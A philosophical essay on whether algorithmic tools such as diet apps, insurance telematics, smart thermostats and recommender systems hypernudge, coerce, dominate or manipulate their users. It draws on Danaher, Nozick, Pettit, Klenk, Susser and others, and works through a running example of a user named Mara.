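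The example assumes that the user has to learn each trick separately. She might instead adopt a general rule, such as writing down what she wants before she opens the app, and then frequent changes to the tricks would matter much less. Such changes make defences ineffective if they depend on recognising a particular trick, but Danaher's remark that "our brains just can't compete" is too strong if users can protect themselves in other ways.

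Software can adapt to each person within seconds, reach millions of people, and draw on what worked with everyone else. That combination is a better candidate for something new than speed or scale alone. A good market trader also reads a customer's face and changes his pitch within seconds, but only for one customer at a time. A billboard reaches millions of people but shows them all the same thing.

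#### Concentration of power

A few companies run many of the most popular tools. Danaher agrees that this may increase inequality of wealth and political power, but he doubts that it is a new threat to autonomy. The Catholic Church once helped to shape the choices of many Europeans throughout each day and throughout their lives. He thinks modern Europeans have more varied choices and live where power is less concentrated.

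In the 2018 paper, Danaher also sees an advantage in concentration in a few companies, because critics and lawyers know which ones to pursue. They did when the scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of using Facebook data to manipulate voters in the 2016 American election. He adds that users can choose smaller, more specialised assistants.

The Church is a good counterexample to the claim that no institution has ever had so much influence. But Danaher's own warning about status quo bias implies that it is the wrong comparison for a person deciding whether to use an app, because someone who gives up a dinner app goes back to cookbooks and supermarkets. Concentration also matters less to independence than the other two differences, because a small company with only one product could hypernudge Mara as effectively as a large one.

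#### Personalisation

Danaher's view of personalisation changed more than his view of concentration. In 2018, he found personalisation largely reassuring. He contrasted it with manipulation, arguing that a personalised tool serves preferences the user has already expressed, and not necessarily the company's. In the later chapter, he finds it hard to say whether personalisation is good or bad on balance. He still thinks it might help people act on their higher-order preferences, but that it might also feed their lower instincts and "perpetuate us at our worst".

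Danaher also mentions a social harm. People who suffer under the same master can recognise their common position and resist together, whereas each user of a personalised tool faces a different master. If every customer of Mara's app saw the same ticked box, one complaint in a newspaper would alert them all, but if each saw a different caption, they might not realise they shared a grievance. However, he cautions against overstating how personal such tools are, since most rely on statistical generalisations from large groups.

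Whether personalisation contrasts with manipulation depends on what the software personalises. It may fit the goal to the user, as when it learns that Mara dislikes cumin and stops offering it. Or it may keep the company's goal and fit only the method to her, as when it learns which caption will sell her the branded stew. The second kind makes manipulation more effective. Danaher's 2018 reassurance holds only for the first kind, and hypernudging in a company's interest is of the second kind.

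### How Danaher's view moved

Before he expressed doubts about hypernudging, Danaher wrote in *Algocracy as Hypernudging* (January 2017) that there was "one crucial distinction" between algorithmic and traditional nudging. Changing the default on a pension plan affects everyone at once, and officials review the change slowly, whereas algorithmic nudges learn from each person and adjust to her. He suggested that this might make the problem with nudging "even more acute."

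The 2018 paper is more sceptical. In it, Danaher says that hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging "by degree and not by kind", and that it is not clearly a distinctive or significant threat. He still worries that a malicious third party might take over a hypernudging system, and he thinks individual users could not deal with that on their own. But he concludes that AI assistants pose no unique threat to autonomy.

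In the 2019 chapter, Danaher calls hypernudging "a distinctively algorithmic mechanism for undermining autonomy" and says that older technology definitely could not do it. He names one other new mechanism, micro-domination, an idea from O'Shea that Danaher had discussed in a 2018 blog post, *Algorithmic Micro-Domination*. After weighing the sceptical reply, he concludes that "it may genuinely be different this time", mainly because of speed, scope and scale.

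The change is partly due to the two texts' different purposes. In the paper, Danaher was advising individuals on whether to use an assistant and wanted to discourage a feeling of helplessness. He wrote the chapter for *Algorithmic Regulation*, which Yeung co-edited, and she commented on a draft. But purpose does not explain the whole change, because the chapter also warns against helplessness, and in a footnote he admits that some of his earlier work, including the 2016 article, leaned towards it. He had also come to think that software could overwhelm people's resistance, and had become less confident that personalisation was benign.

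The two statements about whether hypernudging differs from nudging in degree or in kind are closer than they look. Hypernudging can differ only in speed, reach and precision and still have effects that no slower nudge could have, as in the example of the weekly tricks. The later view is better on this point because it focuses on effects, while the earlier one focuses mainly on mechanisms. But it is still a claim about what such tools could do. To show that they do it, someone would have to measure how often adaptive nudges succeed where fixed ones fail, and whether users notice.

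Danaher (2020), in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, argues that people must assess the effect of algorithmic systems on freedom case by case, and that there are at least five "relatively novel" mechanisms by which these systems promote or undermine it. Systems can promote freedom by filtering choices so that people feel less overwhelmed, and by taking over some decisions to create "cognitive slack", or spare mental capacity. They can undermine it by threatening the rationality of people's decisions, manipulating their choices and subjecting them to micro-domination. Danaher had largely discounted the threat to rationality a year earlier.

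### Is a device worse than a habit?

Critics of assistants tolerate people's own unthinking habits, which is the paradox of internal automaticity. Danaher sees three ways out for them.

- They can accept that habits are just as bad, at least where conscious involvement matters. Their complaint is then about thoughtlessness in general, and assistants are objectionable only so far as they encourage it.
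- They can appeal to the greater control that people have over their own habits, though Danaher doubts that this is enough, because culture shapes habits too.
- They can favour habits because these have deeper roots in biology and culture. Danaher grants that habits are a cheap and useful way of learning, but he thinks that this will not satisfy anyone who wants an explicit justification.

He does not claim that the paradox refutes the critics. He says only that it makes some of their objections "a little bit blunter".

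The philosophers William Bauer and Veljko Dubljević reply that habits and devices are not alike enough for the paradox to arise. They argue that much internal automaticity is good because it is essential to people's sense of autonomy. Some habits are justified because people approve of them on reflection, others because of how people grew up together, and still others because of human evolution. External automation has no such general justification. For example, a navigation assistant may send a driver a certain way because of a contract with a business, and one of the two philosophers reports that this happened to him. A driver who sees no sign that anything is wrong has reason to trust the directions, so Bauer and Dubljević believe that the more closely such an assistant becomes part of people's thinking, the more it threatens their autonomy.

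They also consider an objection from the theory of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook or phone can literally be part of someone's mind. If that is true, an assistant might be no more external than a habit. They answer that the person, and the mind inside the skull, come first, and that any extended mind depends on them. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more recent theory, Shaw and Nave's "Tri-System Theory", in which AI is a third system that supplements or replaces a person's intuition and deliberation, leading to what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think this theory faces significant problems, and defend another. If any such theory is right, it will be harder to say where a user's own thinking stops, but it will still matter who can change what the software contributes.

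Bauer and Dubljević make the stronger argument about independence, and their contract example is the best part of it. Mara's habit of reaching for the salt may be bad for her, but nobody earns a commission on it or can change it overnight. Danaher is right that a culture can instil habits that serve the powerful, but it cannot test ten captions on Mara in two weeks and keep the one that works. His later remark that algorithmic tools are "theirs as well" supplies the distinction his paradox seemed to lack.

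Danaher's position is the stronger one when the complaint is about thoughtlessness itself. He raised the paradox while discussing apps that send affectionate messages to people's partners. If the value of saying "I love you" lies in meaning it at that moment, saying it by reflex removes that value just as using an app does, even though the reflex is one's own. People could not live without habits, but that does not show that any particular habit is good.

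The boundary between internal and external is also not quite the right one for judging independence. Mara might write a small program that sorts recipes by salt and price, and keep it on a computer that nobody else can update. Nobody else could use the program to steer her, though it would be external to her. But the company might instill an internal habit by sending her an alert at six every evening until she opened the app at that hour without thinking.

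## When a device coerces: offers, threats and lockouts

A threat works only if its target knows about it, unlike a hypernudge, which can work on people who never suspect it. The philosopher Robert Nozick included this condition in his 1969 account of coercion, the starting point for most later accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that one party coerces another out of doing something only if he lets her know that he will make it less attractive to her, she believes him, and she refrains partly for that reason. The midnight notice on Mara's app meets these conditions if she approves the stew to save her blood-pressure readings. If she never opens the app that evening, the company may still erase the readings, but it has not coerced her into buying anything.

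It is therefore hard to see how a device could coerce someone who believes she is in charge of it. In 2018, Danaher thought this unlikely. He allowed that a health assistant might threaten its user with higher insurance premiums, but expected such cases to be reasonably obvious. He was probably right about notices like Mara's. But a user can see a price clearly without recognising it as a threat, and a device can remove one of her options without telling her.

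### Worse off than what?

Danaher took his baseline test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A threat leaves someone worse off than the baseline if she refuses, while an offer leaves her better off if she accepts. The baseline can be hard to choose. Kiener, in *Coercion*, retells Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, and one day promises not to beat him the next day if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat or own anyone. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient would prefer as the baseline, which makes the proposal a threat.

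Wertheimer distinguished three ways to set the baseline, which *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university course handout, explains.

- The statistical test asks what would normally and predictably happen to the person if nobody made the proposal.
- The moral test asks what she has a right to.
- The phenomenological test asks how the proposal looks or feels to her.

Suppose a man in a boat will rescue a drowning swimmer only if she pays him ten thousand dollars. His proposal is an offer by the statistical test, since she would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral test if he has a duty to rescue her. Wertheimer did not think one test was right for every purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, his choice of baseline depends on what is at issue when somebody claims to have been coerced.

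### How an insurance discount becomes a penalty

In his 2019 chapter, Danaher worried more about coercion than he had a year earlier. Car and health insurers already "offer" better deals to customers who let software monitor their driving or their health. He argued that refusing could soon affect the premium so much that the offer would become a coercive threat.

He gave no figures, but made-up ones show how this could happen. Suppose an insurer charges every driver 1,000 a year, then cuts the price to 800 for anyone who installs a device that records their driving. Nobody pays more than before, so this is an offer. Four years later, drivers without the device pay 1,400 and drivers with it pay 1,000. A driver who refuses the device now pays 400 more than the old price, and one who accepts it pays the same 1,000 that everybody used to pay without one.

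The insurer could get there by adding 100 a year to the ordinary price and 50 to the monitored one. In every renewal letter it could truthfully tell drivers that the device would save them money, starting at 200 and rising to 250, 300, 350 and finally 400. A rise of 100 on a premium of 1,000 or more is annoying, but few people would call it a threat. Yet a driver who would pay up to 320 a year to keep the device out of her car would refuse it until the saving reached 350, and then give in even though her opinion of the device hadn't changed.

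The same prices could also arise without any plan to penalise refusal. Suppose half the drivers are careful and cost the insurer 800 a year each in claims, while the others cost 1,200. A single price of 1,000 covers everyone's claims. If the careful drivers take the device and the risky ones avoid it because they expect it to count against them, the insurer has to charge the risky drivers 1,200 to cover their claims. If repairs then become more expensive and add 200 to each driver's claims, the two prices rise to 1,000 and 1,400. If nobody had installed a device, everyone would now be paying 1,200.

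| Baseline | Driver who refuses and pays 1,400 | Driver who accepts and pays 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| This year's price without the device: 1,400 | No worse off | 400 better off |
| The original price: 1,000 | 400 worse off | No better off |
| Today's price if no devices existed: 1,200 | 200 worse off | 200 better off |

Someone buying her first policy this year would probably see only the top row and think she is getting a generous discount. A driver who remembers the old price may feel that she is paying a fine, and both would have the arithmetic right.

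The moral baseline is harder to express as a number, because it depends on what the insurer owes its customers. A careful driver who refuses the device because she values her privacy might cost the insurer 1,000 and pay 1,400. If she has a right to a price that reflects her own risk without being recorded, the insurer is threatening to overcharge her. If insurers may charge according to what they know about a customer, the insurer is only making her a poor offer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noted that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before without threatening them. *Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same course, uses this example against Nozick's baseline.

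Frankfurt's merchant is a weaker comparison where the law requires drivers to have insurance, because they cannot simply stop buying it. One of Wertheimer's examples also favours the driver. A synagogue charges non-members so much more for tuition that joining saves them money, and he thought people could reasonably call this price structure coercive.

The insurer's reasons also matter. Kiener reports David Zimmerman's view that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the other party from something better. An insurer would come close to this if it raised the price of the plain policy to push drivers towards the device when it could still sell that policy for 1,000, but not if it raised the price only because its claims had become more expensive. Drivers would get the same letter in both cases, and would need to see the insurer's accounts to know why the price had gone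 up.

Coercion can go partly unnoticed in this way. The driver knows that refusing will cost her money, as Nozick's account requires, but she may not know that the insurer moved the baseline, or why. Danaher expects coercion to be obvious, which is reasonable for a sudden demand but not for a price that changes over several renewals.

### A hidden sale, a locked thermostat and a shock bracelet

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that General Motors (GM) had used a misleading enrolment process to sign drivers up for its OnStar service and a feature called Smart Driver. It also alleged that GM had collected data on drivers' precise locations and behaviour from millions of vehicles and sold it without their consent. According to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026), the data included how often drivers sped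 or braked hard, and data brokers could sell it to insurers, who could charge riskier drivers more. GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after the *New York Times* exposed the sales, and later settled with the FTC.

If the allegations are true, this was a hidden harm, not coercion. A driver who did not know that GM was selling her driving data had no reason to brake more gently to protect her premium, so the sale put no pressure on her driving. That does not make it less serious than a threat, because someone who receives a threat can at least weigh it, complain about it or look for another insurer. GM's customers had agreed to a connected car service, and according to the FTC, the enrolment screens misled them even about that.

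The settlement treats hidden and open monitoring differently. It bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, but the FTC noted that drivers may still send their data directly to insurers in return for discounts. This is a sensible rule about consent, but it does not settle whether an open discount could become coercive. A driver can know exactly what she is agreeing to and still agree only because refusing has become too expensive.

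During hot weather in Colorado on 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy, an American utility, took control of customers' smart thermostats and stopped them from turning up their air conditioning. Denver7, a local television station, reported that about 22,000 households lost control for several hours. They had joined a voluntary scheme that paid $100 for signing up and $25 a year, and let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. Customers could usually override the adjustment, but Xcel said that an energy emergency had prevented this for the first time in the scheme's six years.

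Nobody threatened these customers, so if this was coercion, it was by force. Kiener separates physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning somebody, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, defines force more broadly, to include preventing a person, despite all her efforts, from doing something she wants to do and could otherwise have done alone. The lock seems to fit Lucas's definition, at least for a customer who had no other way to cool her home. But it is more accurate to say that Xcel removed an option, since it did not control anybody's movements or demand anything in return for unlocking the thermostats.

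A device can remove an option without the user noticing, and the lock worked just as well on a customer who was out all afternoon. Whether it wronged her depends on what she had agreed to. Customers had plainly accepted some adjustments in return for money, and the company could argue that a few warm hours were better than a power cut. But overrides had worked for years, which gave customers good reason to think they would keep the final say. If the sign-up screen did not make clear that Xcel could sometimes block overrides, they had not agreed to the lock.

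A lockout becomes coercion when somebody demands payment to end it. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of ransomware, which shuts people out of their data or systems until they pay. It counts a restriction as coercion only if the party imposing it has no independent right to do so. Xcel could argue that its contract gave it that right, but the argument would have been harder to make if it had charged customers fifty dollars to unlock their air conditioning that afternoon.

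The Pavlok shock bracelet looks more like a threat. Suppose its wearer sets it to shock her if she stays in bed after seven. She knows about the penalty, believes in it and gets up to avoid it. But she set the penalty herself, and almost all theorists assume that only another person or group can coerce someone. As long as she can take the bracelet off or change its settings, it is more like an alarm clock with a nasty sound than a robber's threat.

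Danaher warns that an insurer could take over such a system. It might do so without touching the software, by charging customers 400 more unless they wore the bracelet and let the company choose the commitments. Each customer would still put the bracelet on herself, but it would enforce the insurer's demands, and her agreement would be only as free as her choice between the two premiums.

### Power that nobody has to use

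On the day before the lock, Xcel's customers could set their thermostats as they liked, but the company could already take that power away. On the republican view, this capacity was itself a threat to their liberty. Philip Pettit, the best-known recent defender of this view, defined domination in a passage quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025). He wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

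Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave does as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. On this view, a person is free only if they are safe from arbitrary interference across a range of possible circumstances, including ones where the powerful party changes its mind. Pettit also held that not all interference is unjust. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard, and the Pavlok's wearer may feel the same about her bracelet.

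The definition requires that a company can act "with impunity and at will", so it doesn't cover every company that can update a device remotely. Xcel's power was limited because customers could complain to the press and leave the scheme, and the company had to explain itself in public. Those limits did little for anyone who was too hot that afternoon. Mara's position is worse if the company behind her diet app can replace her plan without notice or appeal, although she can still delete the app.

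Most of what devices control matters less than a diet or a heatwave, so Danaher turns to micro-domination, an idea O'Shea developed to describe the lives of disabled people. Staff in a care home may decide when a resident wakes, eats, uses the bathroom or goes outside. Each decision is too minor to take to a court or tribunal, but together they greatly affect the resident's life.

In *Algorithmic Micro-Domination*, Danaher sets two conditions for micro-domination. Each small instance must be genuine domination, meaning that a person is subordinate to someone else's arbitrary will and may face intervention if she steps out of line. Together, the instances must also significantly threaten her freedom. He then describes a day of his own, in which software chose when to wake him, urged him to post on Facebook, reminded him to run, picked his route across town and drove part of the way.

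Much of this day does not seem to meet his first condition. A care-home resident who needs help may have to stay in bed if staff do not come, but Danaher could ignore the reminder to run without consequence. A hundred reminders he can safely ignore might wear down his patience, but they do not make anyone his master. The idea fits better where a company can withhold something the user needs, such as an account or a fair place in a ranking, and where each refusal is too small to justify legal action.

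A reader who commented on the post raised a different objection, that social norms also govern many small choices. The reader added that a fourteen-year-old son would say his parents dominated him whenever they told him to brush his teeth. Danaher's first condition can answer the point about norms. No one person can rewrite a society's norms overnight, so norms do not subject people to anybody's arbitrary will in the way that a company's software might. The son's complaint is harder to answer this way, because his parents can change their rules when they like.

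#### Janet Vertesi's pregnancy

Danaher's main evidence is the case of Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to avoid being a user at all by hiding her pregnancy from online marketers. She wrote in 2014 that an average person's marketing data was worth about 10 cents and a pregnant woman's about $1.50. She paid cash for anything connected with the baby, browsed through Tor, which hides a user's identity, and asked her family not to mention the pregnancy on social media. When an uncle mentioned it in a private Facebook message, she deleted his messages, unfriended him and privately explained why.

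Her husband then went to a local shop to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair on Amazon. A sign behind the cashier warned that the shop could limit purchases of prepaid cards and had to report excessive ones to the authorities. Danaher compares Vertesi to Pettit's happy slave, because she was free from interference by the system only as long as she shopped like everyone else.

Danaher overstates what happened when he writes that Vertesi's attempt to hide from trackers led to her behaviour "being flagged as potentially criminal". In the passage he quotes, Vertesi describes a general warning to customers and does not say that anybody reported her or her husband. The sign was also about a duty to report purchases to the authorities, not a marketer's punishment for hiding from trackers. Danaher concedes that this is only one case and that he would need many more to show that micro-domination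 is widespread.

The case is better evidence of how hard it can be to stop using a device. The authority argument's first premise was that a user can stop. Vertesi could, but it took months of effort, offended a relative and made her look suspicious. Other people's devices caused part of the trouble, since her uncle could reveal the pregnancy from his own account.

#### Gig work and the question of who dominates

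Delivery riders and drivers are a stronger example because an app controls their income. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2023) point out that the software of companies such as Uber and Deliveroo can automatically set workers' tasks, routes, deadlines and pay. They define algorithmic domination as being subject to an uncontrolled power whose operations are determined by an algorithm. A rider can accept or decline a job on his phone, much as Mara accepts or declines a dinner. But he did not set the app's goal, and he may be unable to pay his rent if he declines too often.

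Muldoon and Raekstad argue that a company's owners and managers dominate its riders, and that the algorithm helps sustain this power, even if it looks to a rider as if a computer has replaced the manager. Hamilton reports a related argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anybody because they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram even think that automated government could reduce domination, since less would depend on the moods and prejudices of officials. But they add that people must be able to challenge automated decisions, such as a bank's decisions about loans, or the software may simply pass on the will of its creators.

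Danaher cites the political theorists Hoye and Monaghan, who called big-data systems "functionally agentless" because their actions may be impossible to trace to any person's instructions. If so, the idea of domination would have to cover cases with no human master, and Danaher is willing to extend it that far. He also thinks the tools matter as much as the people behind them, because they determine how far the domination reaches.

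Muldoon and Raekstad have the better answer for devices that a company still runs. Pettit's definition requires a capacity to interfere, and somebody can have that capacity without having planned each act. Perhaps no engineer at Mara's company could explain why the software chose lentils last Tuesday, but the company could change the ranking tomorrow. If the company went bankrupt and the app kept running on a server that nobody could access, it might still rank her dinners badly, but this would be more like having a broken appliance than having a master. Hoye and Monaghan are right that it is harder to hold anyone responsible when nobody can explain the software's choices, but this gives the company more impunity without reducing its power.

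### Weak influence on one person, strong influence on many

The philosophers Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think that critics of automated influence worry too much about what it does to each individual. By "automated influence" they mean using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to shape their behaviour. They consider manipulation worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to choose something much worse than they otherwise would have. By both measures, they judge most online advertising to be a fairly minor wrong to each person it reaches, because the evidence they review suggests that it seldom changes what a given person does and that people are harder to sway when more is at stake.

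Benn and Lazar are more worried about groups. Suppose a ranking changes a customer's dinner on one evening in a hundred. It would change about four of Mara's dinners a year, but a company with a million customers would redirect ten thousand orders every night. They call this "stochastic manipulation", meaning influence that will probably fail with any particular person but reliably shifts a population. A shift of less than one percentage point could decide an election. They conclude that the central problem is a crisis of legitimacy, because a few companies have gained great power over society and individual users' consent does little to justify it.

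This usefully corrects the idea that users are under remote control, but it is less reassuring about coercion. Advertising may work less well when the stakes are high, whereas threats work better. The insurer's customers give in because 400 a year matters to them. A company whose advertising is weak can also still have the power to dominate its users. It could fail to sell Mara a single stew and still be able to replace her diet plan.

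Their evidence also comes mostly from advertising, which people often ignore. Mara asks her assistant for dinners and sees only the six it selects, so its influence could be much stronger than a banner beside a news story. Benn and Lazar themselves regard recommender systems as a more compelling case than advertisements, and they accept that people whose view of the world has changed greatly because of what such systems showed them have suffered a serious wrong. Experiments would have to measure how often an assistant changes a single user's choice.

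## Whether manipulation has to be hidden or intended

The working definition of manipulation leaves open whether it must be hidden or intended. This has to be settled before anyone can measure how often devices manipulate their users. If manipulation requires intention and software has none, a device cannot manipulate anyone, and the people behind it manipulate only when they mean to. If manipulation must be hidden, a company can avoid the charge by labelling its prompts openly.

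Suppose Mara's health assistant comes in four versions.

- Deliberate caption: marketing staff write the "failed week" caption for the branded stew and time it for evenings when Mara seems tired, because tired customers buy more. She knows none of this.
- Learned caption: the company trains its software to get more orders approved. The software tries thousands of captions and timings and settles on the same line at the same hour. No employee has looked at it, and Mara knows nothing.
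- Labelled caption: staff write and time the line as before, but a note below it says that tired customers see it because they buy more, and that the company earns a commission. Mara reads the note, sighs and taps.
- Salt figure: the company shows the salt content beside each dinner because Mara wants less salt and the number helps her compare.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. One method is to lie, as when someone gets his partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from her mother. A manipulator can also play on desires and emotions, or on a known bias such as the tendency to follow the crowd,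 without planting a false belief.

They insist that manipulation must be hidden because people do not feel manipulated by most of the countless influences on them. People can usually reflect on an influence and allow for it. If Mara knew why the caption appeared on evenings when she was tired, she could take that into account before ordering. If she does not know, she acts for reasons she cannot recognise, and she is likely to feel "played" if she finds out later.

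This view also distinguishes manipulation from coercion and from acceptable influence. Suppose Mara understood exactly how the caption worked. If she then bought the stew willingly, it would be hard to say what the company had done wrong, and if she bought it unwillingly, the company would seem to have coerced her. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, calls this the demarcation dilemma and credits the hidden-influence view with avoiding it, but he rejects the view because he thinks people often manipulate one another openly.

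Klenk takes two of his examples from other philosophers. In one, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty enough to cancel. In the other, a man and a recovering alcoholic are competing for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim. She relapses and he gets the job. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in online targeting who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

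Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying to hide what they are doing, and failing. This may be true of the father, who can claim he was only being honest about his feelings. Zaire's case doesn't settle the question either, because she could fully understand targeting and still underestimate how strongly a few hundred pictures of babies affect her. But the rival with the drinks hides nothing, and it is hard to deny that he manipulates his colleague.

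Klenk also finds it odd that a buyer's luck should decide whether a salesman's act is manipulation. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who appeals to buyers' pride manipulates a buyer who misses the trick but not one who happens to spot it, although he does the same thing to both. Klenk adds that requiring manipulation to be hidden encourages people to blame victims for not looking harder, and governments to educate users when they should be restraining companies.

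Susser and colleagues could reply by separating the act from its result, since a lie that deceives nobody is still a lie. They do say that attempted covertness is central, and that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. On this reading, the salesman acts manipulatively towards both buyers but manipulates only one. That answers the point about luck, but not the case of the rival, who never tries to hide anything.

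How much a person must fail to notice is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that they are more likely to choose it than if they were told it has a 10% fatality rate. Any patient can work out the second number from the first, but few will realise that the wording has influenced their choice. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the surgeon's influence is covert only if patients could not easily discover it, and people will disagree about what is easy. A company could exploit that disagreement by explaining its captions on a page two taps away.

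Recent publications still disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common usage in which manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Read strictly, that would cover much harmless advice, since people seldom fully understand why a friend's opinion sways them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) claims only that manipulation "often" operates covertly, which allows for open manipulation, as in the example of the rival with the drinks.

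### Influence that ignores the target's reasons

Klenk would replace hiddenness with carelessness. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if

- they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- they disregard whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator may still care whether such reasons exist. Parents who trick a small child into putting on a coat know it is cold outside, but they choose the trick because it works. Mara's company may likewise believe that lentils are good for her, but whether it manipulated her depends on why it chose the caption.

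Klenk illustrates the test with notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. Would the designers have sent them even if the messages had shown users no reason to be mindful? If so, perhaps because the messages keep people using the app, the designers acted manipulatively. (Klenk's paper gives "no" as the incriminating answer, but his definition requires "yes".)

The account also explains why a smoke alarm does not manipulate anyone. The noise gets people moving before they reflect, but the alarm's designers chose it to tell people about a fire. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk objects that many such influences are harmless, because people often have good reason to react without reflecting.

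The hardest cases for Klenk are ordinary ones, such as a shopkeeper who plays cheerful music because customers then stay longer. The shopkeeper does not care whether the music reveals reasons to buy anything, so on Klenk's account he acts manipulatively. Klenk accepts that many economic exchanges will count as manipulation, and that coercion may turn out to be a form of it. But he holds that "manipulative" describes an influence without condemning it, and that manipulation is often permissible, especially between parents and young children. This is consistent, but it makes the charge against Mara's company much weaker. A critic would still have to explain why the caption is worse than the music, and would probably point to her tiredness or the hidden commission.

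Klenk's definition covers the learned caption. The company wanted its software to get orders approved and did not care how, so by that definition the company acted manipulatively, even without knowing about the caption. The definition works less well if the software itself is treated as the manipulator. In 2021, Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most could not understand causes. If he was right, any influence that a machine chose for itself might be manipulative, including a salt figure.

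The definition also does not address influence that no one aims at. *Rethinking Manipulation*, which presents Klenk's later "indifference view", therefore allows an influence to be non-accidental in two ways. Somebody may aim at it, as when a person shouts "Hold the door!", or it may have the function of affecting people, as much targeted content online does. The learned caption has this function because the company uses the software to win orders.

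### Manipulation that nobody intended

The usual argument for requiring intention is that people often disturb one another's judgement by accident. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who feels dissatisfied with her life after scrolling through photographs of her friends' nights out. If her friend Brandon happens to invite her to a concert at that moment, she may accept for poor reasons, but he has not manipulated her, because he did not know her state of mind. Suppose instead that the social network's software has learned that people like her click on concert advertisements after seeing such photographs, and it shows her an advertisement for the concert. This looks much more like manipulation, but it is hard to say who intended it.

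Graff considers whether the company, its employees or its software could be said to intend the manipulation. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of any it might have. The employees may all truthfully deny having intended the result, since a harm can be foreseeable to a company as a whole even if no single employee could have foreseen it. The claim that algorithms have intentions is too controversial for a critic to rely on safely. Graff concludes that standard accounts of manipulation fit learned curation badly.

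*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) illustrates the problem by defining manipulation as a combination of an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it and plausible deniability. The last component explains why the father's guilt trip seems manipulative even though his daughter can see what he is doing. He can always say he was only telling her how he felt. The incentive may come from another person or system, but the intention must be the manipulator's own, so under this definition the learned caption is not manipulation unless somebody intended it.

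*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a similar objection to the trickery account, which holds that a manipulator intends to lead the target into some kind of mistake. Manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour is hard to classify on that account. The paper suggests that such manipulation may be a greater threat than deliberate manipulation by people using generative AI.

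The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson hold that manipulation need not be intended. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short summary of their view, describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political leaning videos that call for insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, yet the algorithm seems to have manipulated at least the horrified viewers.

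However, if manipulation were any influence that bypasses rational decision-making, far too much would count as manipulation. Pepp and her co-authors raise this difficulty themselves with the case of Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner, he sees somebody who looks very like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. Seeing the stranger bypasses his judgement as thoroughly as any advertisement could, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

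They propose that a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if it is there partly because it tends to influence them in this way. The stranger's face fails this condition, since its effect on people like Daniel does not explain why it looks as it does. The algorithm meets it, since it shows those videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to. The learned caption can also be manipulative, since the software kept it because it sold stew to tired customers. If the software had shown the caption once at random, the condition would not be met.

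Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain what a complex learning system does. His objection would be serious if the test required tracing Mara's caption through the whole network, but a rougher explanation is enough. The company could look up which captions the software tried and dropped, or retrain it without the data that indicates tiredness and see whether the caption disappears. Graff himself explains Alice's advertisement in roughly this way. His objection is stronger for users and regulators, who usually cannot run these checks.

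A baby's cry may be a harder case than Daniel's. Babies presumably cry as they do partly because the sound gets adults to act before they think, but few people would say that a newborn manipulates its parents. Pepp and her co-authors state only a necessary condition, so they can reply that the parents' response is appropriate. But they would then have to say which responses are appropriate, and that would reopen part of the dispute in another form.

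Graff prefers not to settle what "manipulation" means. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining somebody's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares this with negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants has wronged them whatever it intended, and someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs even those who never fall ill. For Graff, an autonomous person must be able to act for good reasons, and her choices must fit her wider projects. If Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French, going to one concert instead would hardly matter, but spending many evenings that way would.

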